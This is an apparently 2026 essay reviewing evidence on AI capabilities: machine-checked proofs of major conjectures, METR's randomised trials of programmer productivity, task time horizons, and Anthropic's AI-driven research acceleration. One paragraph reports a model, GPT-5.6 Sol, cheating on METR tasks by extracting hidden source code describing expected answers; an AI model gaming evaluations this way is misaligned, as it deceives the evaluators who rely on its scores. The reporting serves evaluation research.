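The day after the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI had revealed nothing useful about its procedure or the model's architecture, training or failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a "legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data.

Marcus was wrong about the failure rate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced statistics on the problems attempted, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported the figure of about 4,000 on the day he wrote. A high failure rate does not make the successful proofs less correct, but it matters for predicting how the model will do on the next problem, because anyone who saw only the 372 results would greatly overestimate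 its chance of success.

His other complaints were fair. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and nobody outside the company could use the model. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed systems, and OpenAI declined. So outsiders can check the proofs but can't tell how the model learned to write them, including whether it was trained on millions of artificial theorems with Lean checking its answers. Knowing this would help predict whether the same training would work in medicine.

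### Lean, Mathlib and the argument from cheap checking

The Mathlib library holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Marcus argues that Alpöge and Claude relied heavily on it and on Lean, which he describes as a symbolic AI system. By his account, the proof came from the kind of hybrid he had allowed for in 2023.

They did rely on both, but Lean checks steps that someone or something else has to come up with. Alpöge's code is about seven times as long as all of Mathlib. Models can now extend such libraries very quickly. According to Hales, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. This September, Anthropic produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

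Most of OpenAI's October papers had no complete Lean proof at release, so the model could evidently write up a result without one. But OpenAI might have used Lean to check the model's work during training, so the papers don't show that it could have learned to do this without Lean.

The stronger part of Marcus's argument is about checking. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries. In 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, and a checker can pick it out. Without a checker, the user gets about five correct proofs mixed in with 495 wrong ones, many of them plausible. Checking matters in training too. A reliable program can find and reward the correct proofs among millions of attempts, but one that can be fooled will also reward plausible mistakes.

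Few fields have a checker like Lean. Finding out whether a new drug works takes years of trials, and two good lawyers may disagree about whether a contract is well drafted. Software falls between these and mathematics, since tests catch many mistakes but not all. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who pointed out that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

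Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, also distinguishes problems whose answers can be tested from other problems. He thinks the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He finds this alarming because people can test whether a change to an AI system makes it better. Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about what these methods can do than about how widely they apply. They may also disagree about whether skill gained on checkable problems carries over to others. The proofs can't settle that because they are all in mathematics.

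### The comparison with chess

Marcus is reminded of IBM's computer Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He calls that win an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

OpenAI's model is not much like Deep Blue, which ran on chips designed for chess and examined about 200 million positions a second. OpenAI's model produced results in most broad areas of mathematics, from number theory to theoretical computer science. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, at a cost that Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the rest were general proofs, and a program can't prove a statement about infinitely many numbers by trying every case.

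The comparison with chess is more useful as a warning about what comes next. A machine turned out to be able to play chess without having many other abilities, so the many people who took chess as a sign of general intelligence in 1997 were wrong. Williams considers the possibility that models will similarly solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. GPT-6 Astra's results give this some support, since it improved enormously on ARC-AGI-3's games but not at all on a broad index of other tests. But a chess computer can only play chess, whereas people already use LLMs to write software and answer questions about wedding plans.

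### New ideas or old ones recombined

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. On the night OpenAI released its proof of the conjecture, she wrote to her husband, Scott Aaronson, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of representing information different from the ones researchers had been trying to use. Aaronson published her messages in his post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), which also includes her complaint that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help.

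Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space called a manifold with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports that the model used this trick, and two papers that depend on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

One could describe Sauer's example as recombination, because the trick was already in the literature, but recombining known ideas to answer open questions is a large part of research. Sauer began his comment with the common saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

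Opinions of the result about zeros above 7/8 vary more. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, wrote that it would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). One commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues saw little that was original in it. The paper on the result describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

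In March, before the announcement, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are pretty sure that solving them requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. If Tao was right, Alpöge's code must contain one or the other. Marcus wrote two days after the announcement that, as far as he had heard, the code had introduced no new techniques. That was premature, because Alpöge's note already described new ideas and the chain of theta lifts, but other mathematicians have not yet had time to judge how new or useful these are.

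These results refute the claim that LLMs can only repeat or recombine known answers, since nobody knew the answers and they can't have been in the training data. The results also make Marcus's remark from 2023 hard to defend, except in the narrow sense that a network may still be bad at long multiplication without a calculator. Apple's puzzles showed a similar gap between what a model can work out and what it can carry out step by step. The results are still compatible with the view that models invent far less than the best mathematicians do.

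### Whether an unreadable proof has value

Marcus also objected that the Riemann proof is 250,000 pages long and that nobody has learned any general lessons from it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the number came from Alpöge, who later admitted it was a joke. Alpöge now puts the length at about 60,000 pages and thinks most of them are probably unnecessary. At ten pages a day, reading that many would still take about 16 years.

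The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make the most careful case against such proofs. They distinguish formal proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible ones, which people can understand and share. Unlike an unreadable proof, an intelligible one gives mathematicians ideas they can use and a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anybody else.

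The first loss is smaller than it seems. Anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the checks on Alpöge's code, so they have to trust the checkers but not Alpöge or Anthropic. Mathematicians already rely on colleagues for results outside their speciality, and they can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those consequences are now established.

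The loss of ideas is more serious, although it may be temporary. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the argument themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. In the meantime, pruning can make Lean code much shorter. It cut Math Inc.'s formalisation of a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. A mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has also written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI. He says it still has many problems. If he can fix them, people will have a much shorter proof to learn from.

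Models can also help explain proofs. Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra for two central claims of the Unique Games proof, and it assembled them from passages scattered through the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a blogger whose colleague asked Claude for a better-written version of the whole proof and got one. The blogger wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

Readability matters less to the dispute over LLMs than it does to mathematics. An unreadable proof may be good evidence that the system that produced it can solve new problems, even if the proof teaches people nothing.

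### LeCun's explanation

LeCun does not seem to have replied directly to the proofs. But in Seoul on 12 October, six days after OpenAI's release, he explained why LLMs do well at mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that predicting the next word works very well for tasks such as programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences. He added that most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

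LeCun's point makes more sense if it is about the consequences of each step in a proof. Taken literally, it is a strange description of a new proof, because even Moshkovitz, who knew the subject as well as almost anyone, could not predict the next step in the Unique Games proof. In a formal proof, the rules of logic determine exactly what follows from a step, and a machine can check it at once. These rules are a perfect model of how the system's world behaves, so a system that works on proofs doesn't need to learn one, whereas a robot picking up a wet glass has no such rules to rely on.

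On this reading, the proofs are not evidence against his view that LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence, since he had already made an exception for mathematics. They do count against his old argument about accumulating errors, because a model can make many mistakes and still finish a proof of 17 million lines when Lean rejects the bad steps. Evidence against the rest of his theory would be an LLM doing something comparable where actions have uncertain results and checking is slow, such as running a biology laboratory.

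## Trials that timed programmers with and without AI

LeCun makes the same exception for programming as for mathematics, and many more people use LLMs to write code than to prove theorems. But a model that writes correct code doesn't necessarily save a programmer time. Someone who gets working code in five minutes may have spent twenty describing what they wanted, and may spend another thirty finding out why it broke something else. A fair comparison has to choose at random which tasks are done with AI, because people left to choose for themselves tend to use it where they expect it to help.

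METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial of this kind in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. METR recruited 16 programmers and paid them $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

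Each programmer listed real bugs and features to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could still use search engines when AI was not allowed. They recorded the time they spent on each task, including changes a reviewer asked for. Tasks took about two hours on average.

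The programmers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Those with AI took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the estimates made before the coin flip. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a model that was roughly:

log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(estimated time without AI)

In this model, allowing AI multiplies the time by e^b, which came to 1.19. Tasks therefore took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer.

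Hardly anyone had expected this. The researchers had also described the trial to economists and machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate forecasts. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes two hours without AI:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, beforehand | −39% | 73 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% | 74 minutes |
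| The programmers, beforehand | −24% | 91 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

The interval only just excludes zero, so the slowdown could easily have been very small. The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger. Even if tasks took only 2% longer, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points. They could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But none of them did the same task twice, so they couldn't see directly what difference AI had made.

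### Why experienced programmers lost time

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and much of what mattered about them wasn't written down anywhere a model could read it. The AI was also unreliable. Programmers accepted less than 44% of what it generated and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

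In screen recordings of 74 tasks, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. In the LessWrong discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant admits to having often lost the time AI saved by looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though much less during the study. This participant's result on METR's measure of speed-up was an interval from −200% to +40%. With about 15 tasks per programmer, the trial had too little data to show whether AI helped a particular individual.

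Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Programmers who said the experiment had made them overuse AI had a similar slowdown. These comparisons split a small sample into even smaller ones, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

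It is also unclear whether the programmers got something in return for the lost time. They wrote 47% more lines of code per estimated hour when they could use AI, which might mean more thorough work or just longer code. Some said that working with AI took less effort. If so, a programmer could reasonably prefer to use AI even though it was slower, and might easily think the work took less time because it was easier.

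The researchers did not conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. They thought that it might well save a lot of time for people starting small new projects or working on unfamiliar code, and that better models could reverse the result even for experts on their own projects. Few programmers would choose the trial's tools today. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) adds that the agent in the trial had limited abilities, and that programmers used it interactively instead of leaving it to work alone.

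### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

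Both intervals include zero effect, but METR had a more serious reason to distrust the numbers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called them an unreliable signal of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. Some readers missed the warning, and METR complained in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) that posts were soon claiming it had found an 18% productivity boost.

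The trial lacked the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. Some programmers wouldn't take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. According to METR (2026), one avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to accept working without AI.

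Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so all ten take 72.5 hours instead of 100, a saving of 27.5%. If the programmer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. Recruiting more programmers who do the same would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still be too low.

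The size of the error in METR's case depends on whether programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and in the earlier trial they had badly misjudged its effect. The blogger TFD (2026) checked this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Across the whole sample, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where programmers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So the forecasts were only a weak guide to where AI would help. If the three withheld tasks in the example had gained 12% instead of 80%, the true saving would be 7.1%, and leaving them out would barely change the estimate.

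That is probably too pessimistic, because programmers are likely to have withheld more extreme cases than they submitted. TFD also tried a deliberately generous correction, which assumes that half the work is missing and that the missing half resembles the most favourable cases in the data. This gives a saving of about 20%. The calculation is rough, and TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference. METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound and that programmers were saving more time in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

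Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slow tasks, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also make it hard to say how long a task took. A programmer might spend ten minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. The task could count as taking 20 minutes or 70.

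METR (2026) studied this kind of parallel work without a trial, by analysing 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff. It used an LLM to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. The highest was for the person who ran the most agents at once, at least 2.3 on average, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people choose tasks that suit AI and may use it for work they would not otherwise have done. In one small check, such work made up nearly half of one person's estimated hours. Still, a trial that assigns tasks one by one may miss some of what people gain by running several agents together.

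### How much faster people feel

The largest estimates of time saved come from surveys. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking two-thirds less time. But when respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but the dashboard may hardly improve the research.

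METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that its staff were more cautious because they knew about the 2025 trial, though their work may also differ from other respondents' work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

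These answers can't be compared directly with the follow-up trial, which involved other people and slightly older tools. People can also underestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which participants thought AI had made them about 35% more productive, but the measured gain was larger. So researchers can't correct a programmer's estimate by subtracting 40 points, the amount by which METR's participants overestimated AI's benefit in 2025.

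### Experience, familiar code and better tools

Most earlier trials had favoured AI. In 2023, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, were 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software work and that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Paradis and colleagues measured a 21% speed-up, also on an artificial task.

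The largest trial, by Cui and colleagues, combined three experiments on 4,867 programmers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained more. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that senior programmers who knew their code gained little or nothing measurable.

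METR found that AI slowed programmers down most on the tasks they knew best. Asking an assistant how part of a program works may save a newcomer an hour of reading, but someone with five years on the project already knows, and also has to put into words the context the model lacks. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* cites a study that observed 19 programmers using Cursor and found that the main obstacle was the agent's lack of such tacit knowledge.

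However, Cui and colleagues measured output by counting pull requests (proposed code changes), and programmers can submit more of these by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before randomly assigning them. Even when programmers do write more code, their firm may not finish more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a non-randomised study of 718 firms, found that agents raised pull requests by 23% without a significant rise in completed work. Results are also hard to combine across studies because the measures differ. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of coding assistants, with a single study typically using five.

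| Trial | Work | AI tool | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | One simple program | Copilot | 55.8% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Artificial task | Coding assistant | 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues, 2025 | Normal work at three companies | Copilot | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025 | Own large projects | Mostly Cursor | 19% more time |
| METR, late 2025 | Own projects, some smaller | Newer tools, including agents | 6% less time, many suitable tasks missing |

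The trials differ in several ways, so the table can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the programmers' experience and how much from the tools or the work. The ten people who took part in both METR trials provide better evidence about the tools. The original group of 16 was slower with AI, while the ten who returned seem to have been faster with the later tools. But they had also had more practice by then, and only those willing to return were measured again.

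The follow-up gives less support to METR's explanation for the original slowdown. If large, mature projects were a major cause, the new recruits, many of whom worked on smaller and younger projects, should have gained more than the returning programmers. They gained less, 4% compared with 18%. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap so much, or to the two groups withholding different tasks.

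Most of the favourable results come from tools that programmers have since replaced. In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* claimed that every study in this literature had examined tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents. That is a little too strong, since some programmers in METR's follow-up used agents.

METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could withhold the tasks that suited AI best. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of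 1.8 times.

That is a large gain from changing only the model, but it doesn't show how long the task would have taken without AI. The task also suits LLMs unusually well, because a participant can run the script and immediately see whether it is faster. Someone maintaining a million lines of code also has to satisfy other people, who may take days to reply.

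## What programmers report about coding agents

In 2023, most AI tools for programmers worked like GitHub Copilot: the programmer read each suggested piece of code, accepted or rejected it, and found out later whether the program ran. With an agent, the programmer describes a change, and the agent plans it, edits the code and retries until the tests pass. The programmer may not see any of these steps.

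This suits an unreliable model, because large projects already have thousands of tests that people wrote to catch one another's mistakes. But passing those tests is stronger evidence that code is right on easy jobs than on hard ones. If half of a model's attempts are right and the tests catch 90% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts, 50 right ones and 5 wrong ones pass, so 91% of the code that passes is right. On a harder job, where only 5 attempts in 100 are right, the same tests let through 5 right attempts and about 10 wrong ones. An agent that retries until something passes will then usually deliver code that passes the tests but is wrong.

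In December 2025, Simon Willison, who co-created the web framework Django, asked OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.2, to write a JavaScript version of a Python library that reads web pages. The work took about four and a half hours, much of which he spent on other things. He had good reason to trust code he had mostly not read, because more than 9,000 tests already existed for this kind of library, but few projects have tests that thorough.

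### Programmers who changed their minds

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for training a small chatbot. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents had been little help with it because the code was unusual and they kept trying to replace his design with more common ones. Three months later he wrote that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete in November, but had left about 80% of it to agents, mostly Claude, in December. He still complained that they made wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote overcomplicated code.

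In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent experiment with nanochat's training for about two days. It found around 20 changes that together cut the training time by 11%. Agents had been bad at writing nanochat, but this job was easier for them because every experiment ended in a number that showed whether the change had helped.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, also changed his mind about agents. In July 2025 he advised programmers to stay in control by discussing their code with a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4 in a chat window, instead of letting an agent work alone. By January 2026 he thought that for most projects programmers no longer had much reason to write the code themselves, except for fun. Claude Code had written him a 700-line C library for running a small language-processing model in about five minutes. In about 20 minutes, it had also reproduced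 changes to Redis that he had made over the previous weeks. However, it worked from his design document, and the design had presumably taken much of those weeks.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in 2024 that AI was 90% marketing. In January 2026 he published a hobby project for guitar sound effects and noted that Google's Antigravity agent had written its sound display tool in Python, a language he doesn't know well. METR's researchers had expected AI to help with small new projects in unfamiliar code like this one, even when their trial found that it slowed programmers down. His use of an agent here is little evidence of whether he would trust one with the Linux kernel.

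Alberto Fortin, an engineer with 15 years' experience, was enthusiastic about LLMs until he used them to rebuild his company's infrastructure. In *Why I'm Dialing Back My LLM Usage*, Fortin (2025) describes giving a model an error message and getting back code that more or less fixed the problem but broke something else. He kept feeling that he was a week from finishing, and then a small new error would take another two weeks. He went back to planning and fixing bugs himself, and left the model only small jobs. He also complained that the code was too messy to maintain for years, a problem ordinary tests don't catch.

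Fortin gave up on using agents for large jobs in the middle of 2025. Karpathy and Sanfilippo changed their minds around the end of that year, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. They work on very different things, so better tools are a more likely explanation than a change in their work, although prominent programmers read one another and may have been influenced by that. Both are unusually good at spotting bad code. They may judge their own speed as unreliably as the programmers METR timed, but much of their evidence is about what an agent produced, and other people can inspect some of that.

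### The length of task an agent can finish

METR has a measure of agents' abilities that doesn't depend on how anybody feels. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has each model attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve can be written as:

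P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs, and an agent may finish a 40-hour task in much less time.

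Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning it could finish tasks that take a person about that long. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about twelve hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

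The exact horizons are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a post quoted by Understanding AI, METR's David Rein insisted that people take the warnings about noise literally. The estimates were noisy partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The November update added much longer ones.

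The human times are also uncertain, because METR averages only successful attempts and has to guess the time for tasks that nobody finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty throughout the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every model's time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR had used stronger programmers to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more of METR's data.

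Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a small improvement, but would need a large one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Outside that range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose with task length about as METR assumes.

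Models can also pass a task by cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Companies whose agents work towards passing a test suite face the same problem, usually without an evaluator checking for cheating.

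A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. For tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The companies may define tasks and success differently from METR, but gaps this large are hard to explain by noise in the human times. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

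METR's update also tested models on less tidy tasks. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that we can learn much about real work from test scores, was not surprised by the results but welcomed the new tasks. The results support the sceptics' view that training on checkable answers helps less on tasks whose answers can't be checked. A one-week horizon is good evidence that agents can finish long, well-specified software jobs, but the sceptics mostly dispute whether that ability carries over to other work.

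### When Claude writes 90% of the code

Anthropic has handed more of its programming to agents than most companies have. It stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

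Neither figure measures how much more useful work the company does. If an engineer spends a morning deciding exactly how a function should behave and Claude then types it, Claude has written 100% of the code. Counting lines also favors longer programs. A programmer who replaces 500 confusing lines with 50 clear ones has improved the software but contributed less code than an agent that adds another 500.

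Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate how much merging more code increases a researcher's output. He started from the earlier figure that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that the rest of their work has not sped up. In the simplest of his models, a researcher's output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5, so eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

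Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, 2.8 times the labour gives 1.8 times the progress. The gain in progress is smaller still if AI writes more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain.

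| Multiple of the earlier level | Lines worth as much as before | AI needs 1.83 times the lines |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code | 8 | 4.4 |
| Each researcher's output | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Speed of research, same computing | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Even the filing's 45-fold increase shrinks to about 2.8 in the bottom row of the left-hand column. The formulas also assume that people only write code that is worth their time. Kwa doubts this because his colleagues at METR use AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws how a project's tasks depend on one another. His best guess is that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

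METR then tried to measure the acceleration more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people, examined internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 5 November they reported that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

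The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Much of the acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate.

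METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing for training did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current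 pace to AI.

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, accepts its conclusion and works backwards from it. She estimates that researchers may have to work about ten times as fast for models to improve twice as fast, partly because each improvement is harder to find than the last. By the formula Kwa cites, 3.5 times as fast would be enough. Because these figures differ so much, we can infer little about individual programmers' speed from the company's overall pace, or the reverse.

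METR's assessment is better evidence than the filing because outsiders made it and measured results instead of lines of code. But the results are scores on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. The assessment supports the claim that agents greatly speed up AI research at one company with unusual access to them. LeCun could accept the whole assessment, since he already expects LLMs to be good at programming.

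### When someone else has to review the code

An Anthropic engineer who asks Claude for a change wants it and can judge the result, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software often get AI-written code they didn't ask for, from strangers who may not understand it. Optimized by Otto's *The growing divide between AI hype and software engineering reality* cites a review of 120 open-source projects in which 37 had completely banned AI contributions. Projects that reject them include the compiler collection GCC and the programming language Zig. The Linux kernel allows them if the contributor names the model.

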